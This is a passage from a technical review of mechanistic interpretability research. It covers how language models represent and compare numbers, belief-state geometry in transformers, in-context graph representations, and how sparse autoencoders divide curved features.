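Hindupur and colleagues gave Qwen one worked example and then an unfinished sentence such as "The maximum of 12 and 61 is". The model answered correctly for every pair of different two-digit numbers.

By layer 13, the activations at the first number trace a curve when plotted with PCA. The number also rises steadily along a single direction, and the same is true at the second number. Head 14 of layer 14 then attends from the second number to the first, whatever the first number is, and copies its size across. The activation at the second number now contains the sum

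$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{v}_1 f_1(y_1) + \mathbf{v}_2 f_2(y_2),$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two numbers, $f_1$ and $f_2$ turn each number into a position, and $\mathbf{v}_1$ and $\mathbf{v}_2$ are nearly perpendicular directions (cosine −0.08). Each pair is therefore a point on a plane, with the first number's size as one coordinate and the second's as the other. A straight boundary separates the pairs in which the first number is larger from the rest, much as one separates words that fit on a line from words that don't in Haiku.

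A linear readout of this plane would give a graded difference, small for 61 and 60 and large for 99 and 12. The comparison requires something closer to a yes or no, which the model computes in two stages. Six neurons in layer 14 each respond within a limited region of the plane. Some detect that the numbers fall in a certain range, and others compare them within such a range. Six neurons in layer 15 combine these local results. Over the whole range of inputs, they respond one way when the second number is larger and the opposite way when it is smaller. Their output lies mostly along a single direction, which encodes the answer.

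### Patching the line and the plane

To test these steps, Hindupur and colleagues ran the model on pairs of prompts that differed in one number. For example, the answer is 99 for 99 and 61, and 61 for 12 and 61. They copied part of the activation from the run with 99 into the run with 12. When the patch worked, the model output 12, the first number in the patched prompt. These layers therefore determine which position holds the maximum, and the model retrieves the number itself separately.

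The table gives the percentage of patches that had this effect, judged by the first digit of the answer.

| Part replaced | First number differs | Second number differs |
|---|---|---|
| One direction at the first number, layer 13 | 94.0 | – |
| Whole activation at the first number, layer 13 | 7.2 | – |
| One direction at the second number, layer 13 | 0 | 79.0 |
| Whole activation at the second number, layer 13 | 0 | 98.0 |
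| The plane, layer 14 | 81.0 | 94.8 |
| Whole activation at the second number, layer 14 | 82.5 | 98.5 |
| The answer direction, layer 15 | 100 | 65.5 |

The plane has only two of the residual stream's 3,584 dimensions, yet patching it works nearly as well as patching the whole activation, and much better if every digit of the answer has to be right. When the second number differed, patching the plane produced the right number in 94% of cases, compared with only 11.5% for the whole activation. The plane seems to carry a number's size without its digits, while patching the whole activation also copies digits from the other prompt. For example, when Hindupur and colleagues patched the whole activation from a prompt with 70 into a prompt with 55 and 33, the model answered 30, with its first digit from 33 and its last from 70.

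The result for the first number in layer 13 is harder to accept. Patching one direction succeeded in 94% of cases, while patching the entire activation at the same place succeeded in 7%. Mixed-up digits can't explain the gap, because the score counts only the first digit. A similar gap was the warning sign in the GPT-2 case that Makelov and colleagues examined. Hindupur and colleagues found the layer-13 direction with DAS and acknowledge that their analysis may share the method's weaknesses. They offer the copying head and the twelve neurons as separate evidence. Freezing those neurons while patching the plane sharply reduced the patch's effect. The plane also passes the comparison with full patching that the layer-13 direction fails, so the case for a linear comparison is strongest from layer 14 onwards.

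The two-digit patching tests are also limited by the choice of numbers, which were always at least ten apart, so comparing the first digits would have been enough every time. A line is a poor code for telling apart close numbers such as 61 and 62, because it places neighbouring values close together. Qwen compares such pairs correctly, but we can't tell from the patching tests whether it uses the same line to do so.

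Hindupur and colleagues also claim only that these directions are sufficient to change the answer, so the model might still answer correctly without them, using another mechanism. They limit their conclusion to concepts that have an order but no cycle, which excludes weekdays and months.

### Comparing three numbers

With three numbers, the model seems to keep a running record. At each number after the first, it computes whether that number is the largest so far and stores the result along one direction. At the third number, two heads in layer 14 copy in the sizes of the earlier numbers, and the three sizes add up along three directions. Neurons in layers 14 and 15 again compare the sizes.

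For 40, 70 and 20, the record would be "yes" at 70 and "no" at 20, and the last "yes" marks the maximum. Hindupur and colleagues suspect, but did not establish, that the model finds the answer by something like checking the records from last to first. They did find a head in layer 20 that attends from the end of the prompt to the largest number, after which two dimensions hold the position of the answer.

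The evidence for three numbers is weaker than for two. Patches changed the model's answer too rarely to give a useful success rate, so the researchers measured shifts in the scores of the candidate answers. At the third number, changing the recorded size of the second number had little effect, which suggests that the model relies on the earlier record to decide whether the second number is the largest.

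### What the rest of the curve is for

If a line is enough for comparison, the other dimensions of the number curve need another explanation. In a November 2026 paper on order and identity, Hindupur and colleagues looked for one in the small running-maximum model, which outputs the largest number so far at every step. The model has only two trained parts, a table of 128-dimensional input vectors and a table of output vectors. The attention score between two numbers is proportional to the dot product of their input vectors, so anything useful for comparison has to be in those vectors.

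The model must find the largest number and output which number it is. To find it, the model must give larger numbers higher attention scores than smaller ones. The current number can also attend to itself, so its score for a larger earlier number must exceed its score for itself. The vectors must therefore get longer as the numbers increase. Hindupur and colleagues proved that, for a fixed margin between neighbouring numbers, the most economical solution puts all the vectors on one ray from the origin.

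Suppose the numbers 1, 2 and 3 have lengths 1, 2 and 4 along such a ray. If the current number is 2, the scores are 2, 4 and 8, and 3 correctly gets the highest. But the model can't then output the number with the highest score. If the direction of the ray has dot products of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5 with the three output vectors, the number 1 gives output scores of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5, and the number 3 gives 1.2, 0.4 and 2.0, so the model outputs 3 in both cases. Moving along the ray multiplies all the output scores by the same factor, so it never changes which is highest.

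The vectors therefore need a component off the ray. Write each input vector as $a_i\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{r}_i$, where $\mathbf{p}$ is the order direction and $\mathbf{r}_i$ is everything perpendicular to it. For a current number $q$, the maximum $m$ beats a smaller number $k$ by a margin proportional to

$$a_q(a_m - a_k) + \mathbf{r}_q\cdot(\mathbf{r}_m - \mathbf{r}_k).$$

The first term is the comparison along the line, and the second is interference from the part that identifies the number. When the first term is larger in magnitude, the comparison along the line determines the result. In the trained model, the first term was larger for 99.25% of all combinations of $q$, $m$ and $k$, but for only about 45% of those in which $m$ and $k$ were neighbouring numbers.

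Consistent with this division, patching the order component mostly changes which position the model selects, while patching the rest mostly changes the number it reports. In a test that separated the two more sharply, Hindupur and colleagues replaced a running maximum with a decoy smaller than the previous maximum, then gave the decoy only the order component of the number it had replaced. The model reported the decoy in 87% of cases, although it was not the largest number in the sequence. Patches along other directions had no such effect, but they were also much smaller, so this control can't fully rule out that a patch's size mattered more than its direction.

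The two parts also interfere with each other. Hindupur and colleagues tested all 499,500 pairs of different numbers in both orders. Accuracy was 99.97% when the larger number came second. When it came first, accuracy was 98.8% overall and 56% for neighbouring numbers. In that order, the smaller number's score with the larger one has to exceed its score with itself. The identifying parts of the vectors nearly always favour the opposite result, because each is most similar to itself.

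An earlier paper, *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), analysed 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers and found a similar split. In the matrix of attention scores, one component was about 620 times stronger than the next, and it rose with the size of the number attended to. A separate path copied the identity of the number that received the most attention.

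### Why the curve bends

This explains why the vectors need something besides the order direction, but not why that something is curved. A straight line that misses the origin would also do. Give each number the input vector $(a_i, 1)$ and the output vector $(2a_i, -a_i^2)$. The score for reporting $j$ when the maximum is $i$ is then

$$2a_ia_j - a_j^2 = a_i^2 - (a_i - a_j)^2,$$

which is highest when $j$ equals $i$. The constant second coordinate is enough to identify every number, and comparison still works.

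The trained model didn't find this solution. Its identifying components trace looping curves, even when Hindupur and colleagues changed the decoder so that a ray would have been enough. For numbers below 800, the similarity of two identifying components depended mostly on the gap between the numbers (a model with only the gap as input had an $R^2$ of 0.81). The same symmetry produces waves in word embeddings, but here co-occurrence among the numbers in a sequence can't be its source, because they are drawn independently at random. One candidate is the task, since the correct answers depend on order. Another is packing, since 1,000 numbers share 128 dimensions, but the experiments didn't vary the width. Hindupur and colleagues don't explain the source of the symmetry.

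They say their result supports a "clay-like" view of manifolds, in which different parts of a shape serve different functions and a researcher can change one part without preserving the whole. On the "crystal-like" view, the shape is a single object, and an edit must preserve all of it. They think both views can be right, depending on the computation. Rotating a character-count curve requires the whole curve, while comparing two numbers may need only one direction.

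### One activation, several readers

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher at Goodfire, has argued that this situation should be common. He points out that even if every feature is one-dimensional and has its own direction, an activation isn't necessarily a sum of all the model's features. Different circuits (groups of components that together perform a task) may divide the same activation in different ways.

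In his imaginary example, a model has directions for a thousand animals, all within a space of fifty dimensions. The same space has fifty directions for attributes such as size and furriness, and each animal is a particular mixture of them. Some circuits look up facts about elephants and so read the elephant direction. Others handle rules about furry animals and allergies, or use the size direction for houses and economies as well. The activation has two complete descriptions,

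$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} c_i\,\mathbf{f}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{50} c'_j\,\mathbf{f}'_j,$$

one in terms of animals and the other in terms of attributes. Adding them together would count everything twice.

Neither description alone makes every circuit easy to follow. A circuit that reads size has a thousand small connections when described in terms of animals, and a circuit that recognises a cat has fifty connections when described in terms of attributes. A researcher could list all 1,050 features and halve their strengths to correct the total, but then no number in the list would match the value that a circuit reads. Half of the input to the elephant circuit would seem to come from "elephant" and the other half from fifty attributes. A sparse autoencoder has to use one list, so it will misdescribe some circuits however well it reconstructs the activations.

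Bushnaq counts "elephant" as a feature because some circuit responds to that particular mixture of attributes. The fact that an elephant in this model is only a mixture of attributes doesn't show that the attributes are the real features. Every feature is also a mixture of individual neurons, and few researchers would conclude from this that neurons are the best units for explaining a network.

He therefore recommends starting with the circuits and inferring the features from the directions they read and write. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) developed such a method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which splits each weight matrix into many simple pieces of the form $\mathbf{u}\mathbf{v}^\top$. According to *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), $\mathbf{v}$ determines what a piece reads and $\mathbf{u}$ what it writes. The pieces must add up to the original weights, and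 only a few should matter for any one input. Training searches for the most damaging way to remove the others and penalises any resulting harm to the output. Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their detailed case studies concern pronouns and closing brackets, so it remains unclear whether the method would separate the readers of a number curve.

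### Lines and circles in the number code

Numbers are a natural test of Bushnaq's argument because several computations use them.

| Computation | What it reads | Where researchers found it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the larger number | One direction per number | Qwen2.5-7B, running-maximum model |
| Reporting which number won | Everything except the order direction | Running-maximum model |
| Adding | Circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 | Llama-3.1-8B |
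| Matching a count to a line width | A curve that a head can rotate | Claude 3.5 Haiku |

If the model compares numbers using a line and adds them using circles, then whether the line or the circle is the unit of the number code depends on the operation. For example, 14 and 24 are ten apart on the line but are at the same point on the circle with period 10.

This supports only the milder half of Bushnaq's argument. In the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to number activations, the line and the circles have separate coordinates, so one list can contain them all without counting anything twice, and each circuit can use only the coordinates it needs. Hindupur and colleagues also defined the order and identity components of the running-maximum model to be perpendicular. In the animal example, by contrast, both descriptions cover the same entire space. Numbers would be a similar case if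 the direction used for comparison were made up of the waves used for addition. This is possible, since a sum of waves can approximate a straight line, but finding out would require measuring both computations in one model.

The evidence for the line and the circles comes from different language models. Desai and Pendharkar (2026), in *Artificial Unintelligence?*, partly close this gap with a study of the same version of Qwen. They asked it to move one or two steps forwards or backwards in cycles of digits, months, weekdays and other items, and found a circular arrangement in seven kinds of cycle, including digits. While the model answered questions about one cycle, they switched off a set of neurons important for a second cycle, then gave those neurons the activations they have on questions about the second cycle. When both tasks called for the same step, this restored more of the model's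 preference for the right answer than when the steps differed, by 0.65 on a scale where 1 is full recovery.

So two tasks can both have circular representations and still need different operations. Desai and Pendharkar's result shows that, even within one model, finding a circle doesn't establish what the model does with it. But they patched neurons, not positions on the circles, so the result doesn't show that Qwen uses the circles when it takes a step.

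### Restating the functional explanation

When Qwen compares numbers, its later layers don't seem to use the number curve as a whole, which a functional explanation requires them to do. A line is enough for the comparison, at least when the numbers are well apart. Moving the activation along that line can change the outcome, even if this takes the activation off the curve.

A defender of the functional explanation can respond that each part of the number curve may exist because a different computation reads it, even though none reads the whole curve. Comparison might use a line, addition might use circles, and naming the number might use further dimensions. If so, changing one of these computations during training should change the part it reads.

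The running-maximum model gives this prediction mixed support. As the restated explanation predicts, the main component's share of the variance fell from 70% to 2.7% when attention was based on distance instead of dot products, and the component no longer followed the order of the numbers. The change of decoder is less favourable, because the component formed even though the new decoder didn't need a separate identifying component. The new decoder still used it, which fits the claim about use, but need can't be the reason it formed. An offset line would also have done both jobs, so the bends need some other explanation.

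The restated version is also too easy to defend. Qwen uses numbers in prices, dates, scores and program code, so a defender could attribute any unexplained bend to a reader that nobody has found yet. To explain the shape, a defender has to identify the reader first and then predict which part of the shape would disappear if the model were trained without that reader.

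## Shapes built while reading: belief states and graphs in the prompt

A functional explanation is more convincing if it predicts a shape before anyone looks for it. The theory of belief states does this for networks trained to predict sequences. It derives the shape from the process that generates the training data, without reference to the network's components. Like the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, these shapes depend on everything the model has read so far, so the model must build them again for each text.

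### Belief states and how they change

A hidden Markov model produces tokens while moving between states that an observer can't see. Suppose there are three hidden states, A, B and C. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.7 or moves to one of the other two, with probability 0.15 each, and then emits a token. State A emits "a" with probability 0.6 and "b" or "c" with probability 0.2 each, and states B and C favour "b" and "c" in the same way. This process belongs to the Mess3 family, a common test case in this research.

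An observer who knows the rules but sees only the tokens can assign a probability to each hidden state. This list of probabilities is the belief state. Before any token it is $(0.33, 0.33, 0.33)$, and after "a" it is $(0.6, 0.2, 0.2)$. The process then takes another step before emitting the next token, so the probability of A falls to $0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.15 = 0.48$, and the probabilities of B and C rise to 0.26 each. If the next token is "b", multiplying these by each state's chance of emitting "b" gives 0.096, 0.156 and 0.052. Dividing by their total, 0.304, gives the new belief state, $(0.32, 0.51, 0.17)$.

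This is Bayes' rule. In matrix form, a belief $\eta$ becomes

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

after token $x$, where $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ and emitting $x$, and multiplying by $\mathbf{1}$ adds up the entries.

Three probabilities that sum to 1 define a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each token maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself near one corner. The next token does the same to that copy, so the beliefs an observer can reach form a fractal of copies within copies.

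### The fractal in the residual stream

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a transformer on sequences from a Mess3 process. For every possible input sequence, they recorded the 64-dimensional final-layer activations and calculated the ideal observer's belief. They then fitted a linear regression from activations to beliefs. The projected activations reproduced the fractal in fine detail.

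A regression on 64 dimensions might produce the expected fractal by chance, so Shai and colleagues ran controls. When they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, the fractal remained and the error hardly changed. When they shuffled the beliefs among the input sequences, all the predicted points collapsed to the middle of the triangle, even though the shuffled beliefs still formed the same fractal. The shape also emerged gradually during training, and the regression error shrank as the network's predictions improved.

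However, Mess3 can't show that the network represents more than its next-token prediction. In the example above, the probability that the next token is "a" equals 0.26 plus 0.22 times the belief in state A, so the belief state and the next-token probabilities contain the same information.

A second process distinguishes belief states from next-token predictions. It emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but a predictor must retain the first bit to compute the third. An ideal observer has 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction.

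The transformer kept these states apart. Distances between its representations matched distances between the ideal beliefs ($R^2$ of 0.95) much more closely than distances between the next-token predictions (0.31). The full arrangement appeared only when Shai and colleagues joined the activations from all layers. The final layer can drop distinctions that don't affect the immediate prediction.

Such distinctions are worth keeping because any difference between two possible futures may eventually affect a next token. A recurrent network carries all its memory in one state, and that state provably must preserve every such difference for the network to predict as well as possible. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so Shai and colleagues treat the corresponding claim for transformers as a hypothesis. They did not test whether the network uses the beliefs it represents to perform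 Bayesian updates.

### How attention approximates the update

Bayesian updating goes one token at a time, whereas attention handles all earlier tokens in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a one-layer transformer deals with this mismatch. Its attention head starts from the belief that holds before any token and adds a separate correction for each token. In the process above, a correction shrinks by a factor of 0.55 with each step back. For "a" followed by "b", the sum is

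$$(0.33, 0.33, 0.33) + 0.55\,(0.27, -0.13, -0.13) + (-0.13, 0.27, -0.13) \approx (0.35, 0.53, 0.13).$$

This is close to the correct $(0.32, 0.51, 0.17)$ but leaves out how the tokens' evidence interacts. The activations after attention form a different fractal, which matches these approximate beliefs, and the MLP layer then warps it into the correct one. Both fractals are visible under PCA, without a regression fitted to find them.

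The theory also predicted that a single attention head would fail if the hidden state changes often enough. A token's influence should then alternate between positive and negative with distance, but attention weights can't be negative. Piotrowski and colleagues found that transformers with one head learned an incomplete version of the shape and made worse predictions. Transformers with two heads learned the full shape, with the heads writing in opposite directions. The shape therefore depends on what the model's components can compute as well as on the data.

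In a follow-up, *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five independent processes side by side and merged their outputs into single tokens. Tracking the joint probability of every combination of hidden states would take 242 dimensions, but tracking each process separately takes only 10. In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions held 95% of the variance, and each process had its own plane, nearly perpendicular to the others. Transformers with 480 dimensions, ample room for tracking the joint probabilities, gave similar results, so a shortage of space can't be why the transformer tracks the processes separately.

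The group then replaced some tokens with random ones. This made beliefs about the five processes depend on one another, so tracking them separately lost useful information. The networks' representations still shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and used more only later, if the noise was strong enough. Neither the need to predict well nor weight decay can explain this early stage, because the compact shape made predictions worse and the training didn't include weight decay. Shai and colleagues attribute the stage to a built-in preference for representing the processes separately.

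### Inferring a bell curve from numbers

These networks were small and learned only artificial sequences. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, looked for similar geometry in Llama-3.2-1B, a pre-trained language model. They gave it comma-separated integers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number roughly matched the true distribution.

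The activations just before each prediction reflected both the mean and the standard deviation. When Sarfati and colleagues varied the mean from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations traced a smooth curve. When they varied the standard deviation from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500, the activations traced another curve, roughly perpendicular to the first.

They then steered final-layer activations from a mean of 300 towards 700. The predicted mean rose along both a straight line and the fitted curve, but the predictions became much more spread out along the line, while their standard deviation stayed near 100 along the curve. The curve passes through the average activation for a mean of 500, so some of its success at that point is guaranteed, as it was for the weekday curve.

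Predicting bell curves does not in itself require the bend. To produce a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the model must give each number $k$ a score of

$$\frac{\mu}{\sigma^2}\,k - \frac{k^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

plus any constant. With $\sigma$ fixed, this changes in a straight line as $\mu$ changes. The output step is linear apart from a rescaling of the activation, so a straight line of activations could produce all these distributions if there were no rescaling. The bend must come from something else, perhaps the rescaling itself or the model's departures from exact bell curves.

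The same formula may explain why another test failed. Sarfati and colleagues tried to predict the activation for any mean and standard deviation by adding displacements along the two curves, but the predictions did not match the real activations. In the formula, the effect of the mean depends on the standard deviation, so halving $\sigma$ makes the same change in $\mu$ count four times as much.

"Belief" has a looser meaning here than in the Mess3 experiments. Sarfati and colleagues gave the model 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, then switched to a mean of 700. An observer who assumed a single unchanging distribution would estimate a mean of only about 336 after 100 of the new numbers. The model adjusted much faster, and its predictions temporarily became more spread out. An observer who allowed for sudden changes would also adjust quickly, but the researchers did not derive the curve from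 any such observer. Their evidence is that the activations vary smoothly with the model's predictions, which could be true of any late layer.

### Graphs of familiar words

Llama could have learned the order of numbers in training, but Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, used an order that existed only in the prompt. They placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then generated a list of words by a random walk, moving at each step to a horizontal or vertical neighbour. Llama-3.1-8B read the list and had to continue it with a valid neighbour.

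Park and colleagues averaged the recent activations for each word and plotted the averages with PCA. As the list grew longer, the averages in later layers formed the grid. When the list was made of neighbouring pairs from a ring, the averages formed a ring. In that experiment, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their meanings would suggest, but by layer 26 they were on nearly opposite sides, matching their positions in the ring used to make the list.

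To measure the change, the researchers summed the squared distances between neighbouring words, a quantity called Dirichlet energy. It reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. They also proved that minimising this energy without letting the points collapse together makes the leading principal components match a standard way of drawing the graph. For a ring, these components are the sine and cosine waves that also appear in word embeddings.

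Park and colleagues created a direct conflict with training by arranging the seven days of the week on a ring in shuffled order. The circle in calendar order remained in the first two principal components, while the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model's predictions followed the new ring.

Co-occurrence in the prompt can supply these arrangements, because every step of the walk puts two neighbours in the graph side by side. A table of which words appear next to each other in the prompt therefore describes the graph. The training text can't be the source, because the researchers assigned the words to positions at random and the model's weights did not change while it processed the prompt.

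### Mixing each word with its neighbours

The ICLR blog post *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* proposes how the prompt's statistics could produce the grid. Previous-token heads copy information about each token to the position after it. Induction heads use that information to find what followed earlier occurrences of the current token. If "bird" once followed "apple", it is a valid next step whenever "apple" returns, so the model can continue the walk without a map of the grid.

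The copying also blends each word's activation with that of a neighbour, so a word's average activation over many occurrences contains some of all its neighbours. To test whether this blending is enough to produce a grid, the ICLR Blogposts study gave each of the 16 words a random vector and added the average of its neighbours' vectors. PCA showed no structure before this step and a clear grid after it.

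A ring of ten words shows why. Suppose the words start with perpendicular vectors of length 1, and each word then adds the average of its two neighbours' vectors to its own. The dot product of a mixed vector with itself is 1.5. The dot product of two different words' mixed vectors is 1 if the words are one step apart, 0.25 if they are two steps apart and 0 if they are farther apart. Similarity now depends only on separation around the ring, which is the condition that produces a circle under PCA.

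The study also switched off attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy in the table is the total probability the model assigns to valid next words.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy | Grid in the PCA plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | Clear |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | – |
| 32 leading induction heads | about 0.40 | Still visible |
| 32 leading previous-token heads | about 0.30 | Disrupted |

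The grid can therefore persist when the model performs badly, which suggests that it is a by-product of copying rather than the means of solving the task. This explanation is incomplete because previous-token heads are active from the start, yet the grid becomes clear only after many tokens. Real heads also transform what they copy instead of just adding it.

Prediction also explains this grid poorly. On a square grid without diagonals, two adjacent words have no neighbours in common, so they share no valid next words. Nor do they share any words reachable in exactly two steps, or in any other number. Placing words by the similarity of their possible continuations would therefore give no reason to put adjacent words together, whereas mixing does so automatically.

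Park and colleagues found some evidence on the other side by moving the current word's activation to another word's position in the first two principal components. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the new word in 57% of cases on the grid and 61% on the ring, compared with 17% and 20% without the move. With three components, the figures rose to 68% and 77%. But as with the weekday patches, the move may only make the model treat one word as another, without using the graph's layout.

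*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) examines whether models can use the graph for anything beyond immediately continuing the walk. In one condition, several tokens of instructions separated the walk from the question. The models encoded the graph but had difficulty using it. The ICLR Blogposts study describes such representations as largely "inert".

### A hidden ring in ordinary-looking text

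Leftover context can also mislead researchers who study belief states. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had the language model Gemma-2-2B write 400,000 short documents while steering it at every token along one of eight unrelated SAE directions. The active direction switched 5% of the time, always to one of its two neighbours on a ring Jerpelea chose. A small transformer then learned from the text alone.

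Jerpelea could calculate the ideal observer's beliefs about the active direction exactly. A linear probe recovered them from the small transformer with an $R^2$ of 0.49. A control network, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached 0.41 on the same documents. The two networks did equally well before the first switch in each document, so the small transformer's advantage came from having learned which switches were likely.

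The weekday circle is an arrangement of the days themselves, so its counterpart here is the arrangement of the eight directions rather than a belief about them. When Jerpelea averaged the activations for each direction, the eight averages formed a ring in the right order. But just after the direction switches, the activations may still carry traces of the previous direction, which is always a neighbour of the current one on the ring. Those traces alone could produce the ring, much as previous-token heads can produce a grid.

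Jerpelea therefore used only the tokens before each document's first switch. The ring disappeared from the first two principal components, but a weaker one remained in another plane and explained 38% of the variance between the averages. The true order fitted best of the 2,520 possible orders around a ring, but its fit was unremarkable in the control networks.

This is good evidence that how a hidden variable changes can affect how a network arranges that variable's values. It doesn't settle whether prediction or co-occurrence is responsible, because neighbouring directions also influence the same documents more often than distant ones do. Words typical of one direction would therefore tend to appear near words typical of its neighbours.

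Evidence from models trained on real text is still preliminary. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) found 13 groups of SAE features in Gemma-2-9B whose activity could be described as a mixture of three or four extremes. In five of them, the mixture predicted the next token better than any single feature did, on at least one of two sets of samples. Only one of these five, apparently related to grammatical person, also had a higher steering score than all the randomly assembled groups. Even in that group, the mixture predicted better only near the extremes, whereas a real belief state should be most informative in between.

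### What prediction does and does not require

Predictive need resembles the functional explanation because in both, training preserves certain distinctions to lower the loss. However, predictive need doesn't identify a component that reads the shape as a unit, and it doesn't fully determine the shape, since it requires only that contexts with different futures produce different internal states. A network could scatter the points of the belief triangle at random and predict just as well, provided later layers could still distinguish them. Shai and colleagues (2024) cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the three-bit process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

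Something else must therefore favour the orderly triangle, and the operations that act on it are good candidates. The attention head that Piotrowski and colleagues studied adds up corrections, which works only if adding vectors corresponds to adding evidence. The output step also favours similar activations for similar predictions. These explanations are functional only in the same weak sense as the dot-product explanation of word embeddings.

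Comparing architectures could show how much their components matter. The 2024 paper reports that recurrent networks trained on the same processes also learn the belief geometry, which suggests that the task determines much of it. But in the 2026 follow-up, wider recurrent networks did not concentrate their activity in a few dimensions as cleanly as transformers did. Another test would be to train a transformer to predict several tokens at once. According to the 2024 paper, the same beliefs should form but be spread differently across the layers. If so, the network would represent whichever beliefs it needs for prediction and store them in layers that depend on the later computation.

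## How common multidimensional features are in vision and language models

Researchers had good reason to look for most of the shapes described so far, since calendars are cyclic and numbers are ordered, which suggests circles and helices. Mendel suspected that the known cases were just the easiest to see. A search that doesn't target particular concepts gives a fairer measure of how common such shapes are. Engels and colleagues ran one in Mistral 7B and found such shapes only for weekdays and months among some 2,000 clusters. A newer method, applied to a vision model, suggests that most concepts occupy several dimensions. The two searches rest on different assumptions about what a feature is, so their results can't be compared directly.

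### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

One of the oldest examples comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google released in 2014. In 2020 Nick Cammarata and others described a group of neurons in its early layers that each respond to curves of a particular orientation. Together these orientations span 360 degrees, but with gaps. In 2024 Liv Gorton used sparse autoencoders to find features for most of the missing orientations.

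In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue that these neurons and features are fragments of one continuous curve. Their method groups directions into blocks, and a single block, which they gave 16 dimensions, stayed active for curves of every orientation. When they rotated an artificial curve through a full circle, the block's activity traced a closed loop consisting mainly of three waves. The slowest wave, which completes one cycle per turn, accounted for 59% of the variance, and the waves with two and three cycles per turn accounted for 18% and 12%. The two-cycle wave repeats every 180 degrees, which may explain an old observation that some curve neurons respond the same way when a curve is flipped around.

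Separate orientation detectors could produce the same waves, so the waves don't show that the network treats orientation as a unit. If the detectors are evenly spaced and have the same response profile, the similarity of two orientations depends only on the angle between them. This is enough to produce waves around a circle, as with the months in word embeddings. Fel and colleagues compared the block with a random baseline, but this doesn't rule out separate detectors, because evenly spaced detectors aren't random either. The activations fit both a single orientation feature and a set of separate detectors, and only evidence about how later layers use the activations could favour one of them.

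### How sparse autoencoders divide a curve

The search by Engels and colleagues relied on the tendency of SAEs to cover a circle with many directions instead of two. On a circle of radius 1, representing a point halfway between two perpendicular directions takes a total strength of 1.41 with those two directions, but only 1 with a third direction that points straight at it. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) prove in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* that when a feature is spread evenly over a circle or sphere and the penalty on total strength is mild, adding any such in-between direction lowers the best achievable loss, even though the original directions already span the whole space.

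*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* distinguishes three ways in which SAE features can cover a curve. In compact capture, a small fixed set of features spans the curve's space, and these features are active together along its whole length. In shattering, each stretch of the curve has its own feature. Dilution lies in between, with many features that cover overlapping stretches. In tests on artificial data made from 48 known shapes, compact capture worked best when the SAE could use about four features at once. Shattering occurred when it could use fewer, and dilution when it could use more.

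SAEs trained on Llama-3.1-8B showed dilution, in that adding features well beyond the number of dimensions a curve spans kept improving its reconstruction. On the temperature curve, Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* shows a feature for cold weather at one end and a feature for extreme heat at the other. On the curve of years, some features responded to the last digit, so they were active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. The SAE's design also affected how the features divided a space. On the weekday circle, SAEs that keep only the few strongest features divided the space by angle, while those that penalise total strength divided it along straight boundaries.

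These results suggest that Engels and colleagues missed some shapes, because their search grouped SAE directions by angle. Features that capture a curve compactly can be almost perpendicular, and features for distant stretches of a shattered curve need not point the same way. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* compared ways of grouping features on three known curves. Grouping by similar direction failed to separate the curves, and two measures of which features are active together worked best. A search based on joint activity found curves for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unfamiliar one for the degree of measurement error in scientific text. The search did not estimate how many features are curved.

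### Whether curves use up an SAE's features

If SAEs keep adding features to common curves, they may miss rarer concepts altogether. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when this would happen. They treated training as a problem of dividing $N$ SAE features among the properties in the data so as to minimise

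$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i),$$

where $p_i$ is how often property $i$ occurs and $L_i(n_i)$ is the remaining loss when it receives $n_i$ features. Suppose that frequency falls with rank as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that each extra feature on a curve helps a little less, so that $L_i$ falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of properties found grows only as

$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

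With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, an SAE a hundred times larger finds only about 25 times as many properties. A single very common curve can be enough to limit how many properties an SAE finds. In one simulation where every other property needed just one feature, an SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million properties.

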